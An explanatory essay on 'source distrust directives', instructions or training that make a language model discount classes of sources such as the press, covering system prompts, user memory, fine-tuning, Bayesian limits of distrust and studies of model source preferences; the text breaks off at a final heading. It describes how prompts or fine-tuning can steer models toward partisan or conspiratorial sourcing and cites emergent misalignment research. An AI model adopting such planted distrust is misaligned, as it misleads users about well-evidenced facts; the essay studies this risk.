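# Source Distrust Directives and Their Effect on a Language Model's Wider Reasoning

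## What a source distrust directive is and what it could change

A source distrust directive is an instruction, stored memory or training signal that directs a language model to discount, or give less weight to, every source in a named class. A language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Grok. The class can be as small as one newspaper or as large as "the media" or "official bodies". Companies write these directives into their products, often to correct what they see as a slant in the answers. Users can also create them unintentionally by telling a chatbot whom they distrust.

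The directive "treat this outlet's casualty figures with caution" should change very little. When a user asks how many people died in a bombardment, the model should attribute the outlet's number to the outlet, look for a second count and perhaps give a range. The outlet's report on a rail strike should carry as much weight as before, and so should casualty figures from other sources.

It is much harder to work out what "assume the media are biased" should change. The line gives no direction for the bias, so a model cannot correct for it. It also does not distinguish opinion columns from factual reporting. And it covers the source from which most people, and most chatbots with a search tool, learn about recent events, including announcements by courts, ministries and scientists. A model that took the line literally would have to rely on other sources or accept far fewer claims. In July 2025,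 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave Grok a somewhat narrower instruction. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes it as "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", which, at least as written, does not apply to plain factual reporting.

Distrust directives also differ in strength. Discounting reduces the weight the model gives a source's reports, in the extreme to nothing. Reversal treats a report as evidence against what it says, so that a newspaper's denial of a rumour becomes a reason to believe the rumour. Some instructions about sources are not distrust directives, because they don't single out a class of sources. For example, the prompts in *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in language models, warn the model to evaluate the quality of each source and discard the weaker ones. The model then judges a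 source after reading the document, whereas a distrust directive fixes that judgement beforehand.

### How distrust gets into a model

The quickest way for a developer to add such a directive is through the system prompt, text that comes before the conversation and that users usually don't see. The model processes it together with the user's question. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that changing the system prompt can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update of the model.

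User memory is a less obvious route. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the now common design, in which the assistant stores these notes as text and inserts them into the input of later conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested a memory that began "User does not trust the mainstream media" and went on to mention a theory the user was developing about the integrity of the 2026 US midterm election. The test software placed it in a hidden message just before the question. Unlike a line in a system prompt, the memory was a description of the user and contained no command. Hagar also gave the models no instruction on how to use it, so any discounting had to come from the model's guess at what such a user would want.

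The slowest route is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. A company could fine-tune a model on thousands of answers that dismiss press reports, and the input would then need no instruction about the press.

Distrust can affect a model's use of two kinds of information. One is documents that the system fetches when the user asks a question and adds to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The other is parametric knowledge, which is whatever the model can state from its weights alone. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two by the computation they require, since a model has to process material in its input again for every query but does not have to do this for material in its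 weights. For a distrust directive, the more important difference is probably labelling. A retrieved article comes with its publisher's name, so the model can ignore the article. A date or death toll in the weights may come from a mix of newspapers, encyclopedias and forum posts, with nothing to show what the newspapers contributed.

Models do, however, learn to trust or distrust particular outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that when vision-language models, which process both images and text, rated an article's credibility, the news brand's name could outweigh the content. An instruction to weigh only the evidence and ignore the publisher shrank that effect by 89%. A sentence in the prompt can therefore suppress trust learned in training. But this instruction told the models to ignore all publishers, which is easier to specify than how far to distrust one class of them.

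### Four outcomes

When a chatbot's answers change after someone adds a directive such as "assume the media are biased", the change can be any of four kinds, and press coverage tends not to distinguish them.

A model follows a source distrust directive when it cites or relies on the named class of sources less. For example, if the directive names newspapers and a user asks why a finance minister resigned, the model might quote the resignation letter and the parliamentary record but no newspapers. This is what the directive requested, and the answer may be a good one.

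Models often follow directives about sources only in part. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) measured the effect of listing trusted web domains in a system prompt. With the list, 21% of citations went to a listed site, compared with 12% without it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested distrust instead. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". On average, the two models tested this way still moved somewhat towards the suggested answer. An explicit warning not to trust a retrieved passage reduced its influence but did not remove it. These models had about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger ones may well follow such warnings better.

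Substitution means that another source or authority replaces the distrusted one. Asked about the same minister, the model now cites a party-aligned think tank or the opinions of the company's owner. Some substitution is nearly unavoidable, since an answer has to rest on something, and replacing a newspaper with a court record does no harm. Replacements like the think tank or the owner's opinions are more worrying. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that one Grok user in 2025 received an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. A single screenshot is not enough to show that the new line caused that answer.

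The better-known Grok case is also hard to attribute to a distrust directive. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes logs in which the model looked up Musk's opinions on abortion and immigration but not on mangoes, at a time when its prompt warned of media bias. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, so it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. If that is right, the model searched because of how it understood its own identity, and distrust of the press may not have played a part.

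Hagar's evidence is firmer because the search results stayed fixed and only the memory changed. Across six models, the media-distrust memory shifted the first three citations towards right-leaning publishers about as much as a memory that the user was a Republican did. It also raised the rate of citing an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory by 6.3 percentage points, though a model can cite an article without endorsing it. Most of that rise came from one model, Claude Opus 5.5, and three of the six never cited such an article.

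Spillover is a change in the model's answers on matters that the directive did not name. For example, a model told to distrust the media might be asked whether a common painkiller is safe and answer that drug regulators have reasons to keep quiet about the risks, though nobody told it to doubt regulators. Memories can easily cause spillover because memory systems retrieve stored notes even when they are irrelevant to the question, as *OP-Bench* (2026) found. Pulipaka and colleagues call the result cross-domain leakage, meaning that a memory from one area of life wrongly shapes an answer in another. They found a median failure rate of 53% across 18 models, with a range from 4% to 91%. They had searched for cases likely to cause trouble, so these are not rates for everyday use. When they swapped the memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of between two and twelve, which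 suggests that leakage depends on some thematic link between memory and question. If so, distrust of the press would affect answers about vaccines more readily than answers about recipes.

The closest demonstration involving distrust itself is in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025). The study put conspiracy-minded statements from one theme in the system prompts of four open models, then gave the models survey items from all five themes, one of which was mistrust of science. Average agreement rose above 4.5 on a five-point scale in every theme, including UFOs, where it had started at 2.2. Agreement with two sets of control items barely changed. So the effect of conspiratorial content in a prompt does spread to other conspiracy themes. But the models were predicting survey answers, and the prompts presented the statements as beliefs to adopt,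 which is a much stronger instruction than one to doubt newspapers.

The last outcome is a lasting change in the weights. In a new conversation without the directive, the model still calls a wire report "only a press account" and sets it aside. Emergent misalignment is the reason to take this possibility seriously. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as narrow fine-tuning that leads to broad, though uneven, misalignment, meaning bad conduct on questions far from the training examples. But a broad effect need not be permanent. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports broad misalignment without any training, caused by harmful answers in the prompt. Presenting those answers as demonstrations for the model to continue raised it by about 30 percentage points. A directive could in principle affect reasoning on many topics only while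 it is in the prompt, or it could permanently change only how the model treats newspapers.

### Why a prompt wears off and training does not

In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed while it answers. Each answer depends on those weights and the input text, and a directive in the system prompt affects the answer only as part of that text. The directive has no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that "in-context knowledge is transient".

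Within a conversation, the model's earlier answers remain in its input, so a suspicious tone may continue after the directive that caused it is removed. A directive saved in user memory is included in every new conversation, so the model's character seems to the user to have changed permanently, but deleting the saved note removes the change from the next conversation.

When a directive is fine-tuned into a model, there is no text in the prompt to delete, and editing the prompt could at most mask the directive's effect. Ye and colleagues show how an instruction can be moved from the prompt into the weights by training a model without the prompt to match the outputs of one that has it. On a set of medical questions, a small Llama model scored 59.4% with no special prompt and 66.4% with one. After this training, it scored 76.3% without the prompt. Their prompts were useful, but the procedure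 doesn't require that, and a company could presumably train in a line about biased media the same way. A developer could undo the training by going back to the earlier weights or, if it sits in a separate add-on of the kind Zhong and colleagues generate, by removing the add-on.

### Doubt, accuracy and confidence

Calling a model "more sceptical" can mean that it has better discernment or more general scepticism. Discernment is how well a reader or model separates true claims from false ones. General scepticism is lower acceptance of all claims, true and false, and it can rise while discernment stays the same or falls.

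*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns from one intervention. Language models received a briefing on the persuasion tactics common in misinformation, then rated how believable claims were from 1 to 7. The briefing roughly doubled the gap between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of true and false claims. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, on claims the model reported having no facts about, it lowered the rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and left the rating of false claims unchanged. When the briefing included a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false, it widened Gemini's gap instead of narrowing it.

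A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A cautious model can still be badly calibrated, for instance if it expresses doubt about things it nearly always gets right.

Contrarianism is a tendency to reject a claim because established sources assert it. Conspiratorial reasoning goes further by attributing events to secret plots and treating contrary evidence as part of the plot. *ConspirED* (2025), a dataset of conspiratorial traits, lists extreme distrust of official accounts as one trait and the assumption that the people involved always mean harm as another. This is some reason to suspect that distrust of official sources and conspiratorial reasoning are linked, but many distrustful people don't believe in such plots.

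Suppose a health ministry announces that measles cases have doubled and every newspaper repeats it. A generally sceptical model expresses equal doubt about the figure and about a rumour that the ministry made it up. A contrarian model treats the agreement between the ministry and the press as evidence against the figure. A conspiratorial model attributes the figure to the ministry inflating the count to sell vaccines, and treats the newspapers' silence about this as proof that they are involved.

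### The question, and what would count as a yes

Does an instruction to distrust a class of sources affect only how a model treats those sources, or does it also make the model more conspiratorial, more contrarian or worse calibrated about other things? A drop in newspaper citations would not settle this, because the model may simply be following the instruction. Citing a partisan think tank instead would be unwelcome, but it would not settle the question either, because the model may only be substituting one source for another.

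To show that a source distrust directive affects a model's wider reasoning, researchers would need to ask the same model questions outside the class of sources the directive names, with and without the directive, and with the same documents available. With the directive, the model would have to reject more true claims without catching more false ones, explain events by hidden plots more often, or state a confidence that matches its accuracy less well. A harmless sentence in the same position should not have the same effect. For this comparison, Hagar used a memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. To show a lasting change, the difference would have to remain after the directive is removed.

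Hagar's experiment comes close to testing whether a distrust directive affects reasoning beyond its scope, but it cannot settle the question. All five of its questions concerned the 2026 midterms, and the distrust memory mentioned a theory about that election, so no question was clearly outside the directive's scope. A fair test must also allow for the possibility that wider effects are beneficial. For example, the directive about casualty figures might lead a model to check every source's casualty figures, which goes beyond its instructions but may improve its answers.

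## When discounting a class of sources is rational and when it becomes contrarianism

A reader who learns that a newspaper has a slant should give its reports less weight. Probability theory can be used to work out how much less, and when distrust becomes contrarianism. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a consistent reasoner should hold after receiving new evidence. Language models don't work through this calculation when they answer, but it provides a standard for judging their answers.

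### The weight of a report

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A claim with a 1% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 99. When a report about the claim arrives, the reasoner multiplies:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this ratio determines which way belief moves. A ratio above 1 raises belief, one below 1 lowers it, and one of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

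Suppose a rumour holds that a city's water company and the health ministry are hiding a mass poisoning. Only 1 in 100 rumours of this kind is true, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A fringe website then reports the rumour as fact. The website is careless, but it is three times as likely to run such a story if it is true as if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The national press denies the rumour. If newspapers deny 90% of false rumours of this kind and 1.8% of true ones, their denial has a likelihood ratio of 1.8/90, or 1/50.

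| How the reader treats the press denial | Ratio of the denial | Odds after both reports | Belief in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts its full weight | 1/50 | 3 to 4,950 | 0.06% |
| Discounts it in part | 1/5 | 3 to 495 | 0.6% |
| Ignores it | 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Reverses it | 50 | 150 to 99 | 60% |

A reader who ignores the press thinks the plot is about fifty times as likely as a trusting reader does, but still considers it 97% likely to be false. Discounting a source only removes evidence, so belief moves towards whatever the remaining evidence supports. If the reader ignores the website too, belief returns to the prior of 1%. The reader can find the plot more likely than not from these two reports only by counting the denial as support for it, and this reversal is what distinguishes contrarianism from caution.

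Reversal requires a very unusual source. For a denial to have a ratio of 50, newspapers would have to deny 90% of true rumours and only 1.8% of false ones. They would need to know which rumours were true and then deny almost none of the false ones. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) argues that a systematic liar's reports still vary predictably with the truth, unlike those of a source that answers at random. Laziness and partisanship usually make a source less informative, which moves its ratio towards 1, and seldom make it a dependable guide to the opposite of what it reports.

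Even a firm belief in a cover-up doesn't justify taking a denial as confirmation. Suppose the reader is certain that the newspapers would deny the poisoning if it had happened. They would also deny it 90% of the time if it had not, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and belief in the plot comes to 3.3%. Under the cover-up theory, the denial is no evidence against the plot, but it is also almost no evidence for it.

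Discounting can still produce a false belief when the reader has enough other bad sources. If five fringe websites independently reach the same conclusion, each with a ratio of 3, a reader who ignores the press becomes 71% confident in it, while a reader who counts the press denial stays below 5%. The harm from a source distrust directive therefore depends partly on what the model reads instead, so substitution matters even without reversal.

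### Ten newspapers and one wire report

Multiplying the ratios of five websites is only valid if the websites are independent, in the sense that they don't simply repeat one another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, works out what happens otherwise. For two sources that agree, the combined ratio is the ratio of the original source multiplied by this term:

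probability that the other source agrees, given the original report and a true claim ÷ probability that it agrees, given the original report and a false claim

If the other source repeats the original whether or not the claim is true, the two probabilities are equal and the term is 1, so its agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector", and one of his examples is a follower who believes whatever a guru believes.

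In the poisoning example, ten newspapers that reprint one wire agency's denial have a joint ratio of about 1/50, the same as the agency alone, so belief stays at 0.06%. Two newsrooms that investigate separately have a joint ratio of 1/2,500, which lowers belief to about 0.001%. Likewise, if four of the five fringe websites copied the story from the fifth, a reader who ignores the press should have a belief of 3%, not 71%.

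An outlet can add some evidence without being fully independent. An editor who calls the hospitals before printing the agency's story is more likely to print it if it is accurate, so the decision to print it is evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, gives the example of scientists in other fields who accept climate change because they trust the specialists. Most of them have not looked at the data, but their agreement still counts because they have good reasons for choosing whom to trust. This is compatible with Goldman's arithmetic if the reader is unsure how good the specialists are, since an informed person's decision to rely on them is evidence that they are good.

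Readers can also mistake independent sources for dependent ones. Nguyen describes conspiracy theories that attribute the findings of separate climate scientists to a single hidden source, so that a hundred results count as one. A directive about "the media" can lead to a similar error because it treats thousands of organisations as one speaker. The error alone is fairly harmless here, because counting all the denials once, at 1/50, still leaves the probability of the plot at 0.06%. It becomes serious when the reader also decides that the supposed single speaker is dishonest.

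### Judging a class by its average

Members of a class such as "the media" differ in quality, so applying a single discount to all of them wastes information. Suppose half of the newspapers are careful, with the ratio of 1/50 used above, and half are worthless, denying 90% of rumours whether true or false. A newspaper picked at random then denies 90% of false rumours and about 46% of true ones, so its denial has a ratio of roughly 1/2.

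A ratio of 1/2 is correct for a reader who cannot tell the newspapers apart. But newspapers print their names on their articles, so a reader who knows which ones are careful can do much better. A denial from a careful newspaper should lower belief in the poisoning from 3% to 0.06%, while a denial from a worthless newspaper should leave it at 3%. Using the class average lowers belief to 1.5% in both cases, which gives too little weight to the careful newspaper and too much to the worthless one.

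If half of all newspapers are careful, half are worthless, and a reader trusts them all moderately, a rule to ignore all newspapers corrects the reader's excess trust in the worthless half but increases the unwarranted distrust of the careful half. Discounting a whole class therefore does little harm when its sources are similar in quality or when nobody can tell them apart, and the most harm when a few are excellent and easy to identify.

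### When the reader must also work out whom to trust

The discussion so far treats the ratios as known, but in practice a reader often doesn't know how reliable a source is and uses its reports to find out. Merdes and colleagues compare two formal models in which each report changes both belief in the claim and trust in the source.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a source as either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The reader assigns a probability r that the source is reliable. If a randomizer affirms half of all claims, an assertion has a likelihood ratio of (1 + r)/(1 − r). Trust of 50% gives a ratio of 3, like the fringe website's, and trust of 96% gives about 50, like the press's. The ratio falls to 1 at zero trust and can't go lower, so in this model even complete distrust only discounts an assertion and never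 makes it evidence against the claim.

Trust in a source falls sharply when it reports something improbable. A reader who has 50% trust in the website and thinks the poisoning is 1% likely should, after reading the website's report, raise the likelihood of the poisoning to about 3% and lower their trust in the website to 2%. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in sources and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model.

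The same arithmetic can lead a reader to distrust a good source. If a reader is already 90% sure of the poisoning and has 50% trust in a newspaper, the newspaper's denial lowers belief in the poisoning to 75% and trust in the newspaper to 17%. A reader who thinks of reliability as a single quality of the newspaper will then also give less weight to its reports on elections and earthquakes. This spillover can result from a mistaken starting belief even when the reader's reasoning is sound.

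Erik Olsson's model allows reversal, in which a report counts as evidence against what it asserts. Reliability runs from 0, for a source that is always wrong, through 0.5, for one that answers at random, to 1, for one that is always right. The reader spreads belief over this whole range, with an average of M. A report multiplies the odds of what it asserts by M/(1 − M), so it lowers those odds when M is below 0.5. Reversing the press denial at full strength, as in the last row of the table, would require an M of about 0.02. The reader would have to expect the press to be right on such questions about one time in fifty.

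Merdes and colleagues object that in this model the reader's starting beliefs can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. This happens easily under the model's equations. Suppose a reader starts out 99% sure of the poisoning, with an average trust in the press of two thirds. The first denial lowers belief to 98% and trust to about 0.5. The second hardly changes belief but lowers trust to 0.41. The third raises belief in the poisoning. The reader has become a contrarian about this newspaper just by hearing it repeat its denial, with no independent sign that it was wrong. It is less clear whether people actually treat a source's claims as evidence for the opposite in this way, though Merdes and colleagues see tentative laboratory evidence for it in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018).

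Updating trust in this way is also of little use. Merdes and colleagues simulated readers who received ten reports from one source and revised their belief in the claim and their trust in the source after each. They ran 1,000 sequences for every combination of source accuracy and base rate, the share of claims that are true. When the readers began with no information about the claim, both models were about as accurate as a reader whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66. Neither model detected a systematic liar. The readers could compare reports only with their own uncertain beliefs, so if they initially trusted a consistent liar, its consistency made it seem reliable. Distrust has a much better basis when it comes from comparing a source's past reports with outcomes that are now known than when it comes from disagreement.

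### How one set of facts can push two people apart

Jern and colleagues show that two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and each become surer of an opposite view. Psychologists call this belief polarization and have often treated it as a sign of irrationality. If the two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and nothing else affects the evidence, their beliefs must shift in the same direction. Their beliefs can shift in opposite directions when a third factor, such as bias among researchers, also influences the evidence and they start with different beliefs about that factor.

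Their main example is a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced. A hypothetical supporter, Alice, is 80% sure that it deters crime and 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that studies are usually right when the expert consensus is right, but that researcher bias makes them as likely to be wrong as right when the consensus is wrong. Conflicting studies are then evidence that the consensus is wrong. Since Alice thinks the consensus is against her, the conflict supports her view, and on Jern and colleagues' numbers her belief rises to about 88%. An opponent with mirror-image beliefs moves just as far the other way.

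Suspicion of a class of sources can therefore cause mixed evidence to strengthen a person's existing beliefs. Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results don't rule out the possibility that participants reasoned like Alice. In their simulations of situations where divergence was possible, pairs of reasoners with randomly chosen assumptions diverged in about 5% to 12% of trials.

They also ran an experiment in which 417 people learned how common several diseases were, saw two contradictory test results, and judged which of two classes of disease a patient had. In one condition, the results named a common disease from the more likely class and a rare disease from the other, so the rational response was to dismiss the rare result as an error and become more certain. Among people reminded that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition.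 Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain. They call this "qualified support", which seems fair because prior beliefs affected how people used the evidence, but many participants did not follow the model.

### The case for distrusting a whole class

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Interests and track records can count against an entire class of sources.

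His evidence on interests is a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund studies of more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. But a reader who knows only the sponsor has good reason to discount a company's favourable result, and to give an unfavourable one much more weight because it goes against the company's interests.

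Shared incentives also weaken the value of agreement. Goldman notes that a whole discipline may exaggerate its findings to protect its funding, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much its members' support for one another is worth. *Value of independence between experts* argues that groups are less likely to accept a false hypothesis when they bring a wider range of critical viewpoints to it. Sources with the same training, owners and audience may all miss the same mistake.

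Track records are probably the best basis for distrusting a whole class of sources, and a layperson can sometimes check them. Goldman observes that few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see on the day whether the prediction was correct. Press reports on criminal cases or official statistics could be checked the same way once a verdict or a final count is available. However, a poor record on one subject does not establish a poor record on others.

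Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, considers the harder case in which every available expert may have a bias or interests that differ from the listener's. He distinguishes lacking good grounds to trust someone from having good grounds to distrust them. In the poisoning example, a lack of grounds for trust justifies moving the ratio towards 1. Only evidence that a source tends to report the opposite of the truth would justify moving it past 1.

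Broad distrust is sometimes clearly right. Nguyen gives the example of an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise, who would have done well to believe that most people were corrupt and out to undermine the truth. Whether distrust is justified therefore depends on what the sources are actually like, so we can't judge it by the reader's reasoning alone.

### Echo chambers and theories that seal themselves

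The main philosophical case against class-wide distrust comes from Nguyen's account of echo chambers. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear certain voices, and hearing them can correct the problem. Members of an echo chamber do hear outsiders, but they have already learned to regard them as dishonest or unreliable, and they place unusually high trust in one another. More exposure to outside evidence therefore does them little good and may do harm.

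An echo chamber can also contain what Nguyen calls a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. A leader predicts that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs. When they do, members dismiss the denial because they expected it, and the correct prediction gives them a reason to trust the leader more. Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring at a pizza restaurant in Washington. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the online forum where the theory had grown decided that he was a paid actor and that the event confirmed the plot.

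Nguyen describes the beliefs and actions of people in such groups as "surprisingly close to rational" once the distrust is in place. That is right about the loss of contrary evidence, but the arithmetic of the poisoning example suggests that it overstates how rational it is to count a predicted denial as confirmation. Outsiders would deny a false theory almost as reliably as a true one, so predicting their denial should earn the leader very little extra trust. The forum also mistakenly treated the absence of captives as support for its theory, when that outcome was much more likely if the theory was false. Even a theory that can accommodate any evidence cannot gain support from all of it, so if a denial would strengthen the theory, a confession or the absence of a denial must weaken it.

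Philosophers disagree about whether echo chambers are always bad for their members. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that the polarization behind them does not require any individual to be irrational, though the result is often bad for the group. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (2022) replies that bubbles and echo chambers are all intrinsically problematic and that people inside them should try to get out. On either view, members cannot rely on the sources they distrust to discover that their distrust is unjustified.

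Distrust is also hard to confine because most knowledge relies on long chains of trust. Nguyen points out that his belief in climate change depends on journalists, who rely on scientific institutions, and that even a climatologist relies on statisticians, chemists and programmers. Someone who rejects one source in the chain may lose access to evidence from people they never meant to doubt.

A source distrust directive creates only half of an echo chamber, because it lowers trust in outsiders without raising trust in any insider. A model would come closer to Nguyen's description if it replaced the press with one favoured authority, or if the directive warned that the press would lie about a particular subject.

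### What general warnings do to people

Psychologists have repeatedly found that warning people about misinformation lowers their belief in true claims as well as false ones. These warnings resemble source distrust directives, but they don't instruct people to distrust a named class of sources.

The largest of these studies, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024), had 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, depending on the group, and there was also a control group. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

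In the United States, the two versions of fact-checking lowered ratings of false statements by about 0.35 and 0.37 points, and one also lowered ratings of true statements by 0.11. News coverage of misinformation was less selective, lowering ratings of false statements by 0.14 or 0.27, depending on the version, and ratings of true statements by about 0.13. In Poland, four of the six treatments lowered belief in true statements, by 0.13 to 0.16, while only the fact-checks lowered belief in false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant.

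Only the American fact-checks improved discernment, and one version of the news coverage worsened it in Poland. Hoes and colleagues had rewritten each intervention to avoid the side effect, for example by teaching people to spot bias instead of fake news. The new versions did no better, but more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the relevant difference. The American effects, good and bad, had disappeared a week later. Participants' stated trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions mostly did not change, so people can become more sceptical of individual claims without losing trust in the sources behind them. A later correction disclosed funding from Meta, Facebook's owner.

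Small drops in belief can be harmful because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. If 95 of every 100 stories a person reads are true, an equal loss of belief in true and false stories does harm 19 times as often as it does good.

Games that teach players the tricks of misinformation have had a similar effect. Their designers compare them to vaccination because they expose players to a weakened form of these tricks. Earlier studies found that players of *Bad News*, the best-known game, became better at rejecting false posts. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using a method that separates discernment from a general readiness to answer "false". When the true and false items were comparable, the games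 increased only this readiness. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also cite an earlier experiment by Clayton and colleagues, which found that a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in both true and false headlines.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 353 Canadian students rated 24 false and 8 true tweets before and after playing either *Bad News* or Tetris. After *Bad News*, students' belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true tweets fell by 0.51. Their ability to tell the two apart did not improve. The earlier study that these experiments were meant to replicate had used 18 false tweets and only three true ones, so it had little chance of detecting a drop in belief in the true ones.

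Better training may avoid the side effect. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that players' discernment improved when the games included exercises with feedback. Players learn from feedback when they have wrongly rejected something true, which they cannot learn from a warning alone. Researchers still disagree about whether the games improve discernment or risk making people more sceptical of all news, according to *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review that cites work from 2026.

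## How language models weigh sources in retrieved text

The effect of a source distrust directive depends on how much weight the model already gives each source. Even without a directive, models favour some kinds of source over others, though repeating a claim can cancel that preference. Developers can also set a source's weight numerically, outside the prompt, which provides a useful comparison for written instructions such as "assume the media are biased".

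### Where credibility can enter

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many people died in a factory fire. A RAG system typically goes through six steps:

1. **Query.** The model or other software turns the question into a search query. The query could limit the search to certain websites, but few mainstream systems let users set such a limit, according to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*.
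2. **Retrieval.** Software represents the query and every document as lists of numbers and collects the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. The publisher's identity usually plays no part. Credibility can enter earlier, when someone decides which documents the collection will contain.
3. **Ranking.** The system sorts the collected documents and keeps the top few. Standard systems sort by similarity to the query alone, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out, so a clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same topic can score alike. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, describe more elaborate systems that also consider credibility and date.
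4. **Reading.** The system puts the chosen documents into the model's input, with or without the publisher's name. It could add a credibility label here, but most systems don't.
5. **Answer.** If a newspaper reports 12 deaths and an anonymous post reports 40, the model has to favour one number, give both or decline to answer.
6. **Citation.** The model attaches sources to its statements. It can take the number from one document and cite another. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding authorship information to the documents can change how well a model attributes its answers.

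A verbal directive can influence how a model reads, answers and cites, and also the search query if the model writes it. Retrieval and ranking usually run in separate software that never receives the directive. A model told to distrust newspapers may therefore still receive only newspaper articles.

### What models do with source names

Publishers' names affect models' choices even when nobody asks them to consider the names. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave models three articles about each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and had them choose one. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would still pick a right-leaning story if it carried one of those outlets' names. Smaller models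 had weaker preferences.

An instruction not to favour any source did little to reduce these preferences and sometimes strengthened them. More specific instructions worked better in a second task, choosing between sellers on Amazon. When instructed to prioritise price, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. It may be easier to make a model use a stated criterion than to stop it using an unstated one. A source distrust directive is only partly specific, because it identifies which sources to distrust but not how far to discount them.

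Some of these preferences are sensible. Khan and colleagues found that models chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics, but only 19% of the time on computer vision. A directive that names a whole class of sources applies regardless of topic.

The preferences remain strong in newer models. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They looked at pairs of results in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one. When the worse item came from a website the model generally favoured and the better item from one it generally avoided, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time in the reverse case and 19% of the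 time when it had no clear preference between the websites. Hiding the websites' names weakened the preferences, so the names themselves had some influence.

Models penalised items from avoided websites more than they rewarded items from favoured ones. Song and colleagues did not test whether this is also true of news. If it is, a directive that moved newspapers into the avoided group could make a model pass over their articles even when these were clearly better.

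### Government, newspapers, then everyone else

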